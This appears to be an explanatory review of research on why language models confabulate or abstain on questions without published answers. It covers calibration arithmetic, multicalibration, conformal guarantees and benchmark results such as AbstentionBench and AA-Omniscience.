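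*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2, which respond to known or unknown players, films, songs and cities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter version refuse almost every question, while strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1. The features were found in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, yet they also affected refusals in the chat version. It looks as if pretraining produces the ability to recognise names and post-training then connects it to refusing.

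If so, a model without that connection should recognise unfamiliar names and answer anyway. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found this in four Polish models asked about famous, obscure and invented people and places. Using simple measurements of the models' internal activity before they began to answer, Brzezinka could tell which name in a pair was famous and which was invented at least 95% of the time. But in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, the models refused twice and hedged once.

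*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different sequence in ten models from five families. The parts of the network that push towards answering mostly act early, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. They also leaned towards declining 32% of the questions they could have answered. These findings are hard to reconcile with Claude's apparent default of declining. The models had different training and the study used a different method, so there may be no single circuit that all models share.

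### Familiar topics with missing details

If recognising a name is enough to switch off the default refusal, questions are risky when they ask for an unpublished detail about a familiar topic. A chatbot's training text includes plenty about migraine tablets and chamomile, but neither name indicates that nobody has studied them together. A question about an invented drug would probably be safer, because the model would not recognise the name.

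But familiarity also makes errors less common. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 about people, places and other subjects of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. It correctly answered 5% of the questions about the least popular subjects and 52% of those about the most popular.

The errors that remained were harder to spot. Cheang and colleagues separated errors that draw on strong associations with the subject from errors that hardly depend on the subject. For example, a model that has often seen "Obama" near "Chicago" may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Errors based on association rose from 1% of answers on the least popular subjects to 14% on the most popular. Inside the model, they look much like correct recall. Given one of these errors and a correct answer, existing detectors could tell which was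 which only 48% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For errors that hardly depend on the subject, they succeeded 86% to 93% of the time.

*Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that in roughly 40% to 70% of models' errors, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one. For example, a model asked who directed a film might name a better-known director instead of the actual one.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists and found that they made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one. With GPT at its high setting, the error rate was 8.2% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% when the wrong candidate was less famous. Fame alone therefore doesn't explain the errors. The paper attributes them to specific associations, such as one between a scientist and a university or a prize,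 which can override the detail that determines the answer.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that newer models can also claim to know made-up names. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 14% to 20% of the names in one set.

None of these experiments used silent questions. They asked about things with recorded answers, such as Karpathy's papers and Obama's birthplace. The more training text there is about such a subject, the more likely it is to include the answer, which is why familiarity lowers the error rate. The training text has no answer to a silent question, so a familiar topic can still prompt the model to answer but does much less to make that answer correct. This follows from the findings, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

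### Do models learn "nobody knows" from text?

Models may abstain on declared unknowns because writers do, but this is still a hypothesis. Ferrando and colleagues found suggestive evidence in a Gemma chat model, where the activation of one feature tended to differ between questions the model went on to get right and ones it got wrong. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on sentences about undisclosed or uncertain facts, such as news reports that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". So the model seems to use something it learned from statements of ignorance when its own answer is unreliable. The link is loose, since the feature distinguished right answers from wrong ones in only about 73% of pairs, and the model answered in all of those cases rather than abstaining.

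In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that whether a model refuses to answer can depend on a cue in the question. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. It refused none of the 296 questions about events before its training data ended, though it answered 156 of them wrongly. On the questions about later events, nearly all of which name a year, it refused 147 times and gave 246 wrong answers. This suggests the model had learned to refuse when it saw a recent date rather than when it lacked the answer, although a recent date did not always lead to a refusal. Kazei's set includes many questions written to provoke refusals, and larger models may behave differently.

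If models rely on such cues, they should abstain when a question resembles those that writers call open, such as whether alien life exists or who will win next year's election. A question about one tea and one tablet doesn't resemble them. But post-training could produce the same pattern, because developers give models examples of good refusals, and the easiest examples to write are about famous mysteries and future events. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether models that have had only pretraining answer "nobody knows" more often on topics where more of their training documents contain that answer.

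### Is confabulation built in?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account entirely. It argues that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, learns how words relate to each other but has nothing that tracks truth, so the model produces fiction where those relations are sparse. On this view, changing the rewards can't cure the problem, and developers have to connect the model to an outside system that checks its claims. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) also argues that hallucination is inevitable, assuming that there will always be situations a model's training didn't cover. It cites a paper by Suzuki and colleagues whose title takes a middle position, that hallucinations are inevitable but "can be made statistically negligible".

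OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied an earlier version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Even a small model can do this. If it has learned no Māori, it can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to judge which questions it can answer.

OpenAI is right as a matter of logic, because a program that always prints "I don't know" never confabulates. But nobody would use that program, so the dispute is about whether a model can abstain on the right questions and still answer the rest. Some of the evidence counts against the strong claim about architecture. Brzezinka's models carried a clear signal of which names were unfamiliar, and Nguyen and colleagues could predict which questions were unanswerable more accurately by reading a small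 part of the network than from the models' own behaviour. In both cases the models contained useful information but answered regardless, and training might be able to change that.

A weaker version of the claim holds up better. A model seems able to detect something closer to how much it has seen about a subject than to whether its answer is true. When Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions the models had got wrong, they learned to refuse 82% of those where the error had little to do with the subject, but only 33% of those where it came from a strong association. Detecting familiarity is enough for a model to decline a question about an invented athlete. But it makes the model more likely to answer a question about a well-known tablet and a well-known tea, and developers would need training examples of that kind to counteract this.

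## How can a model be calibrated overall and overconfident on unanswered questions?

A model can be slightly underconfident on common questions and very overconfident on rare ones, and the two errors can cancel out in a calibration test. They stop cancelling out when people ask the model a higher proportion of rare questions than the test included.

Let C be the confidence a model states in an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if, for every confidence level c that it uses,

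P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

Kalai and colleagues credit this definition to Dawid. It compares confidence with accuracy only across all answers with the same confidence level, regardless of topic.

Developers can calibrate a model, but they can't make it give the correct probability for every question. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. A particular answer is either right or wrong, so its probability of being right may be 1 or 0, and nobody could learn all those values without seeing every possible question. Calibration is a coarser goal, so a perfectly calibrated model could still be overconfident about citations for theorems and underconfident about the capitals of US states.

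If some questions are silent and the rest are documented, meaning that a published source answers them, then at any confidence level

accuracy = (silent share × accuracy on silent questions) + (documented share × accuracy on documented questions)

A model is calibrated overall if, at each confidence level, its average accuracy across all questions matches its confidence. Its accuracy can still be lower than its confidence on questions experts leave unanswered, as long as it is higher on the questions they answer. If the proportion of unanswered questions then changes, the average accuracy changes too, even if the model stays the same.

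### One model and 10,000 questions

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people ask a model 10,000 questions, of which 9,000 are documented and 1,000 are silent. The model answers 85% of the documented questions correctly and 35% of the silent ones. (A silent question can have a right answer; for example, the baker knows why the bakery closed.) The model states 80% confidence every time.

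The model correctly answers 7,650 of the 9,000 documented questions (85%) and 350 of the 1,000 silent ones (35%), or 8,000 of 10,000 in total. Since it is 80% confident in every answer, it is calibrated overall. But it is 5 points underconfident on documented questions and 45 points overconfident on silent ones. These errors cancel because there are nine times as many documented questions.

Suppose people search the web first and ask the model only if the search fails. They find answers to 90% of the documented questions and 10% of the silent ones, perhaps because a neighbour explained the bakery's closure on a local forum. That leaves 900 questions of each kind. The model gets 765 of the documented ones and 315 of the silent ones right, or 60% overall, but still states 80% confidence. Silent questions now account for 585 of its 720 errors, or about 81%, up from 650 of 2,000, or 32.5%, when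 people asked the model everything.

The effect depends on how much more often a search fails on silent questions than on documented ones. Here it fails nine times as often (90% against 10%), so the ratio of silent to documented questions rises from 1:9 to 1:1. If the search settled only half of the documented questions, silent ones would make up 17% of what remained, and accuracy would fall only to 77%. Many people also don't search first. In the browsing data that Iannelli and Ai analysed, about a third of chatbot sessions had a search before the first message. If a third of the model's questions came from failed searches and the rest had the original mix, accuracy would be about 73%.

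The documented questions left over after a search are probably harder than the others, because a search settles the easy ones first, but the example assumes they are no harder. If the model got only 60% of the leftover documented questions right, its overall accuracy would fall to 47.5%, and the share of its errors on questions that experts left unanswered would be 62% instead of 81%. Selection could therefore lower accuracy more than the example suggests, with a smaller share of the errors due to expert silence and a larger share due to obscurity.

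### When is a guess worth making?

Whether 60% accuracy is acceptable depends on what an error costs. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error scores −L. If the chance of being right is p, an answer scores on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when p(1 + L) > L, which means

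p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. With no penalty it is 0, so any guess is worth making. It rises to 50% at L = 1, 75% at L = 3, and 90% at L = 9. At L = 3, one error cancels three right answers, so a model has to get three out of four right to break even. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best rule for trading errors against refusals.

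With L = 3, the model in the example always answers, because its stated confidence of 80% is above the 75% threshold. Its mean score is 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = +0.20 on the original questions and 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = −0.60 on those left after the search. On average, it gains 0.4 points per documented question and loses 1.6 per silent one. On the questions left after the search, always answering "I don't know" would score higher.

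Real models have fallen below zero in the same way. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule with each question. All four had negative scores at both L = 3 and L = 9, so fewer than 75% of their attempted answers were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. SimpleQA questions have known answers, so a model can misjudge its chances of being right even when experts have published the fact.

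### A model whose confidence tracks the gap

A second model could know exactly as much as the first but state 85% confidence on documented questions and 35% on silent ones. It would also be calibrated, with the same 80% average confidence on the original questions. But with L = 3, it would answer the documented questions and abstain on the silent ones.

| | 80% on everything, all questions | 80% on everything, after search | 85% or 35%, all questions | 85% or 35%, after search |
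|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent share of questions | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Answer rate | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy of answers given | 80% | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 20 | 40 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Mean score at L = 3 | +0.20 | −0.60 | +0.36 | +0.20 |

For the second model, selection raises abstention from 10% to 50% but leaves the accuracy of its answers at 85%. The extra abstentions make it less useful to people, but it doesn't mislead them more often. The argument that selection produces confident errors therefore depends on whether a model's confidence drops on questions that experts leave unanswered.

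The Brier score distinguishes these two models, although both have a calibration error of zero. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. On the original questions, the first model scores 0.160 and the second 0.138. Detommaso and colleagues show that the Brier score is the calibration error plus the variation in outcomes that remains among answers with the same confidence. More variation remains for the first model because it gives both good and bad answers 80% confidence. The difference is small on the original questions, where a tenth are silent, but it grows after the search, when the scores are 0.280 and 0.178.

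A model's stated confidence can be inexact and still lead it to abstain when it should. Suppose a correct answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores zero. At L = 3, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%. A model that stated 70% confidence on questions experts leave unanswered would therefore abstain correctly, even if that were twice its true accuracy. At L = 1, its stated confidence would have to be below 50% for it to abstain. At L = 0.5, the threshold is 33%, so even a model that accurately stated 35% confidence should answer. It would be wrong on 65% of these questions, but anyone who saw its stated confidence would know to expect that.

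### Hidden groups in real tests

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a similar pattern in answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For computer security answers to which a separate program had given 70% to 80% confidence, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the program looked well calibrated. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% for the rest, even though average confidence was almost the same in both groups. The program had already been calibrated topic by topic, so checking each subject separately would have missed the problem.

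Calibration can also differ with the language of the question. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared eight model families in more than 100 languages and found that calibration differed systematically between English and the others.

An older experiment comes closer to the mixture in the example. For *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained BERT, a tiny model by current standards, to find answers in short passages from one dataset, SQuAD. They then tested it on SQuAD and five other datasets, including news articles and trivia. When BERT's confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. On an equal mix of these SQuAD and non-SQuAD questions, it would have been right 62.5% of the time and seemed nearly calibrated.

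Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a change in the mix itself, in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They tested three small models on multiple-choice science questions. For each model, they used a sample of questions with known answers, a third of them hard, to set a confidence cutoff above which no more than 10% of answers should be wrong. They then applied the cutoff to a test set in which half the questions were hard.

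When the share of hard questions rose from 33% to 50%, error rates exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3 4B. When the mix stayed the same, they exceeded it in 9% to 11% of trials. The excess was often small, since Qwen's average error rate after the change was 9.9%. But the change in the mix was also small compared with the worked example, where silent questions go from 10% to 50%.

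Salem and colleagues defined a hard question as one on which the model's own uncertainty was high, so their result could have followed from the definition. When they repeated the experiment using a different model to rate difficulty, the limit still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but the improvement may not carry over to new kinds of questions. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that separate programs trained to judge a model's answers improved calibration on familiar tasks, but not consistently on unfamiliar code and factual questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trained a model's confidence on mathematics and tested it on science and trivia, where it was better calibrated than the strongest comparable method, though still imperfect. On SimpleQA, a rival method was better calibrated, but *CALIBER* was better at ranking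 right answers above wrong ones. All these test questions have answer keys, so the results show only that improvements in calibration can fail to transfer between documented subjects.

### Learning when to distrust confidence

Kamath and colleagues tried to correct BERT's overconfidence with a second program that predicted whether BERT's answer was right. The program used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and one other dataset, then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and a dataset it had not seen. When the cutoff for answering was set so that 80% of the answers given were right, the system answered 56.1% of the questions, compared with 48.2% using BERT's own confidence. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would have let it answer 74.9%.

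The benefit almost disappeared when all the test questions came from one source. That fits the arithmetic above, where a single cutoff causes problems because it is applied to a mixture of questions.

Kamath and colleagues had less success detecting questions that the passage did not answer at all. Their program scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for a baseline that treats every question alike. They suggest that this is a very different task. A question from an unfamiliar dataset often looks unusual, while an unanswerable question can look just like an answerable one, as the question about the herbal tea and the migraine tablet does. Current models are far more capable than BERT, but unanswerable questions can still look answerable.

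*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) instead proposes abstaining where the stated confidence is likely to be wrong, even if it is high. That is the right aim for the first model in the example. But a program has to learn where confidence is wrong from examples with known answers, and nobody has the answers to questions experts leave unanswered.

### Calibrating each group

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a form of fairness. In the paper's example, a bank predicts who will repay a loan. If few people in a poor community repay, the bank could give everyone there the same low probability. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community but unfair to the people in it who would repay.

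For a group g, the requirement is

P(Y = 1 | C = c, g) = c

for every confidence level c, up to a small tolerance. The groups may overlap, so that one question can count as medical, local and recent. Because of the overlap, correcting one group can upset another, and the algorithm has to work in rounds. In each round it finds the group and confidence level where the total squared error from miscalibration is largest, and moves those answers to their true accuracy. Every such correction also lowers the overall squared error, so the process has to end, and the final predictions are at least as accurate as the original ones.

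In the worked example, the algorithm would turn the first model into the second with two corrections. It would lower confidence from 80% to 35% on the unanswered questions, then raise it from 80% to 85% on the documented ones.

A bank can group loan applicants by age or income, but questions to a chatbot don't come with such labels, so Detommaso and colleagues made their own groups. They clustered questions with similar wording and content, and had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Across four sets of questions, adding these groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone.

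Fedorova and colleagues found that groups based on reasoning also improved calibration across topics when they left the topics out entirely. If a model's reasoning is inconsistent on unanswered questions, as it is on hard documented ones, a correction learned on documented questions might help with both. Nobody has tested this on unanswered questions, and a model that reasons smoothly from other teas to this one would show no sign of trouble.

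Multicalibration can even protect against a selection effect that developers haven't seen. *HappyMap* (2023) explains this result, which comes from Kim and colleagues, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends it. It assumes that the selection depends only on features the groups capture, and that the relation between questions and right answers stays the same. In the worked example, the search multiplies each silent question's share of the total by five and each documented question's share by about 0.56. The second model is calibrated in both groups, so it stays calibrated after the search, as it would for any other mix of the two. But if the search also removes the easier documented questions, the groups have to capture obscurity as well as silence.

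Salem and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea, with a separate cutoff for easy, medium and hard questions. After the mix changed, Qwen and Llama no longer went over the error limit in any trial, while Gemma went over it in 11% of trials. A stricter version, designed to protect all groups at once, cut Qwen's answer rate from 84.9% to 47.8% and Llama's from 69.5% to 47.5%, even with an unchanged mix.

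### Why not guarantee every answer?

People care more about whether the answer in front of them is right than about average accuracy. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for example by 10 to 15 points. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients and wrong for every patient under 25, if such patients are rare enough.

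Statisticians can guarantee the 95% average without assuming anything about how blood pressure behaves, as long as new patients come from the same population as the old ones. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee 95% for each individual patient unless it gives infinitely wide ranges. This is because, without assumptions, any one patient might respond differently from all the others, and no amount of data on the others can rule this out.

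Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to meet it is to be right for 99.5% of patients overall. Even if all the failures fell in one group containing a tenth of patients, they would affect only 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. If unanswered questions are 1% of what people ask, the crude method requires being right 99.95% of the time overall, and a model could reach that only by giving answers so vague that they are nearly useless.

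This theorem concerns numerical ranges, but the same difficulty arises with text. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an average guarantee can give easy prompts more protection than they need and hard prompts too little. Its method aims for guarantees that depend on chosen features of the prompt. Barber and colleagues likewise found that guarantees become possible when someone limits in advance which groups they must cover. So the theorem does not rule out a guarantee for questions that experts leave unanswered, but developers would have to be able to recognise those questions as a group and have data on them.

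Even then, a guarantee can fail in practice. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a system that abstains to keep its error rate below 10% when conditions change. The method allows a 10% chance of exceeding that limit, so two or three failures in 27 tests would be expected. The system exceeded it in 4 tests with one underlying model and 6 with another. A simpler rule based on uncertainty did about as well, exceeding the limit in 5 and 3 tests respectively.

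### A group without an answer key

Each of these remedies needs a large enough sample of questions with known answers. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama to a new set of questions with only 25 labelled examples, their method could not certify any answers. A model with a true error rate of 10% would get all 25 right about 7% of the time (0.9 to the power of 25), so even a perfect score would not rule out that error rate with 95% certainty. Ruling it out would take at least 29 right answers in a row.

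Silent questions usually have no labelled examples. This is a particular risk for methods like the one by Salem and colleagues, which apply a broader group's cutoff when a group is too small to have its own. Silent questions would then get a cutoff based almost entirely on documented ones, which is what goes wrong for the first model in the worked example.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that developers can't estimate a model's accuracy on new questions without labels unless they assume something about how those questions differ from the old ones. The idea behind the proof is to imagine two worlds in which people ask the same unanswered questions and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but 35% of the answers are true in one world and 80% in the other. Any measurement that doesn't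 use the true answers gives the same result in both worlds, so developers can't use it to tell which world they are in.

Garg and colleagues also built a method that estimates accuracy from confidence, and it worked well on many sets of altered or unfamiliar images. This is consistent with the proof, because those images may have met the method's assumptions. One common assumption is that the new questions are just a different mix of the old ones, in which case developers can give more weight to the old questions that resemble the new. But tests with an answer key leave out questions that experts leave unanswered, so the old questions may include none that resemble them.

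Another approach is to ask the model the same question twice and see whether the answers agree. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, used this to adjust confidence without any labels. It brought confidence much closer to accuracy across nine models and five sets of maths and general questions. Zollo and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it covers agreement and not truth. They make the difference explicit:

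gap between confidence and accuracy ≤ gap between confidence and agreement + gap between agreement and accuracy

Their method makes the first gap on the right small. Measuring the last one requires an answer key. If a model answers nine times out of ten that the tea is safe, its agreement is high whether or not the tea is safe. The guarantee also requires calibration questions from the same population as the questions people will later ask.

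Developers can get some labels by other means, such as asking the baker why the bakery closed, or waiting for a trial of the tea and checking the model's old answers against the result. But questions that somebody can settle later may be easier than those that stay unanswered, so developers again need an assumption to apply what they find to the rest.

Researchers don't need an answer key to count how often a model gives a definite answer. If specialists have searched the literature and confirmed that no source covers a question, any such answer lacks published support. The count would then show whether the model abstains when it should, but not whether the right confidence for the tea and the tablet is 35% or 80%.

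## How often are models wrong on questions without a published answer?

How often a model gives a definite answer when it should abstain depends heavily on the kind of question. The leading models of 2024, for example, did far better on famous mysteries than on medical questions with missing details.

### Famous mysteries

In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions that models should decline to answer. It also contains ordinary questions to test whether models abstain too often. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

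One category consists of questions with no "documented, commonly agreed-upon answer", which would stay unanswerable even if the asker added more detail. Models did well on these questions and struggled with all the other categories, such as questions with false premises or missing details. This counts against the simple claim that models err more on unanswered questions, because this category should have been among the hardest if the lack of an answer were enough to make a model guess.

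Most of the test questions seem to be ones that writers have already described as unanswered. Some come from the collection by Amayuelas and colleagues, and others from Known Unknowns, which covers topics such as future events and unsolved problems. Models can imitate what writers have said about such questions, so good scores are weak evidence of how models handle questions that nobody has described as unanswered.

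The scores may also be too high. The datasets are public, and Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the questions in training. They also define abstention broadly, so a reply can count if it expresses uncertainty or adds a caveat. That is reasonable for a mystery such as alien life, where a chatbot can give a good reply by describing three theories and adding that nobody knows. But a confident "yes, those are safe together" followed by advice to see a doctor might also count, which is much less reassuring.

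A small language model classified which replies were abstentions and matched human judgement on 88% of a sample. At that error rate, the scores can't reliably distinguish an abstention rate of 70% from one of 75%. But the errors are far too few to explain the gap in abstention rates between famous mysteries and the medical questions.

### Questions with a missing detail

The medical questions came from the MediQ dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues made a second version of each question by deleting all the information about the patient. A question about the best treatment might then include no age, symptoms or test results. A doctor would ask about the patient first, but the models almost never did anything similar.

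It doesn't follow that chatbots get nearly all unanswerable medical questions wrong. People who ask about their own health usually mention at least a symptom, and a doctor could answer the MediQ questions if someone restored the deleted text. The models failed to notice that a question left out information, whereas the question about the herbal tea and the migraine tablet is unanswerable because the research is missing. A model could learn to ask how old the patient is and still invent an interaction between the tea and the tablet. To measure how often models invent such answers, researchers would need medical questions that specialists have confirmed to be open, which MediQ wasn't built from.

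Kirichenko and colleagues made similar changes to maths and science problems, keeping only the final question. A word problem about a fruit stall might become "How many apples are left?" Models trained to reason often made up the missing information and used it to solve the problem.

These reasoning models write out a series of steps before they answer. The researchers found that two of them abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was lower even in maths and science, where reasoning models are strongest. Their written steps often included doubts that the final answer left out. When the researchers let one of the models reason for longer, it got more of the answerable problems right, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

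The 24% figure is easy to overstate because it comes from only two models, both modest in size and from early 2025. Varying how much OpenAI's o1 reasoned gave mixed results. Size made almost no difference to abstention, at least within the Llama family, where the largest model had about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest.

Training examples may matter more than model size. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published a copy after each stage of post-training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could see when its behaviour changed. In the first two stages, the model learned from example replies and comparisons between replies, and it got better at abstaining on most kinds of unanswerable question. But it got worse on questions with missing details, perhaps because few training examples had this problem. In the last stage, the developers rewarded the model for correct answers to problems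 that a program could check, and it abstained less.

If the missing examples are the reason, silent questions should cause the same trouble, because developers have few labelled examples of those either.

### Bacteria that don't exist

No source can answer a question about something that doesn't exist, but usually no source records the answer as unknown either. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 200 invented names for bacteria. A quarter were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and another quarter were invented Latin, such as "Solispira lumina". The other half each included part of a real name. "Mycobacterium ferrum" uses a real genus, and "Temporibacter coli" borrows the second word of *Escherichia coli*.

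The researchers asked 57 models, released between 2023 and 2025, to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive. They told the models to reply "NA" if the name was not a real species. In 33.6% of 11,399 replies, the model claimed at least limited knowledge.

The 33.6% is the rate at which models accepted a false name. Münch and colleagues call these replies hallucinations, but the models didn't have to describe the bacteria. If asked to, a model that claimed limited knowledge of "Amber Field" might have invented a shape and a habitat for it, or admitted that it couldn't give any. The rate of invented facts could therefore be higher or lower.

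The average also covers very different models. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model, accepted 92% of the names. Among models released in 2025, GPT-5 accepted 2.5%, Grok 4 accepted 4%, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, accepted 0.5%. The average doesn't describe what a typical user would experience, because it gives an old model that few people use the same weight as GPT-5.

The instructions helped them a lot, though. Münch and colleagues compared three versions of the instructions on another small model, Llama 3 8B. With the shortest version, which didn't mention fake species, it accepted 98% of the names. When the instructions included replying "NA" to fake species, it still accepted 97.5%. The rate fell to 74% only when the instructions also defined each level of knowledge by things like the number of scientific articles. People who ask a chatbot about a bacterium don't write instructions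 like these. *When the Text Is Silent* found that newer models can still make this mistake.

Since an unfamiliar name can itself prompt a model to decline, invented bacteria are a poor substitute for silent questions about familiar subjects.

Münch and colleagues came closer to such questions when they asked 22 models to rate their knowledge of 3,884 real species. They compared the ratings with the number of Google results for each name, which ranged from 118 million for *Escherichia coli* to four for *Qipengyuania xiamenensis*. GPT-4's ratings followed the Google counts fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.36 and rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 species, compared with 111 for GPT-4.

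Some models have a reasonable sense of how much people have written about a species. That would help with a question about the little-studied *Qipengyuania xiamenensis*, but not with a question about something that nobody has measured in *Escherichia coli*. Because so much has been written about *E. coli*, a model that relies on the amount of text would expect to know the answer.

When models in the study described the traits of real species, their more confident answers tended to be more accurate. The researchers could check this only for traits recorded in a database, so the study doesn't show whether the same is true for unrecorded traits.

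### Obscure facts

To separate the effect of expert silence from that of obscurity, we need to know how often models guess about obscure but published facts. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, provides current figures. Its questions cover health, law, business, software, science and the humanities, and all have known answers.

The company publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model:

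hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Its October figures were 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

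The formula for these percentages leaves out correct answers, so 59% is not GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate across all questions. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and a partial answer or none to the other 41%. The published rates and scores for three of the models allow a rough estimate of how each handled 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
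|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |

About 1 in 5 of Claude Opus 5.5's definite answers on this test are wrong, even though its hallucination rate is 50%. It also answers more questions correctly than the other two models. A model that answers most questions correctly can have a high hallucination rate and still make few errors overall, because it has few questions left to guess at.

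Whether the extra guesses are worthwhile depends on the penalty for an error. Artificial Analysis subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains (L = 1 in the scoring rule described earlier). On this measure Carbon leads with 54, followed by Opus with 48 and Argon with 46. If the penalty were three times as large, Carbon and Argon would score about 44 and 42, and Opus about 13. If it were nine times as large, Argon would lead with about 29, and Opus would score far below zero. The models didn't take the test under these larger penalties, though, and might have guessed less if the instructions had stated them.

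For silent questions, the hallucination rate is more useful than overall accuracy because it measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. The training text doesn't contain answers to these questions. If models responded to them as they do to the facts they fail to recall on this test, GPT-6.2 Astra would give a definite answer to about 59% of silent questions and Gemini 4 Argon to about 4%.

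That assumption is doubtful. A question about a well-known tablet may lack the signs of obscurity that can come with a question about, say, the date of a minor court ruling. The test also asks for facts with one correct answer, while many questions without a published answer call for a judgement, such as whether two things are safe together. But the gap between 4% and 59% shows how much the choice of model can matter. Argon's result also shows that reasoning training need not make models guess, since its reasoning was set to high during the test.

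Models have improved quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 13. Less than a year later, Carbon scored 54, after the company had removed the questions that had become too easy.

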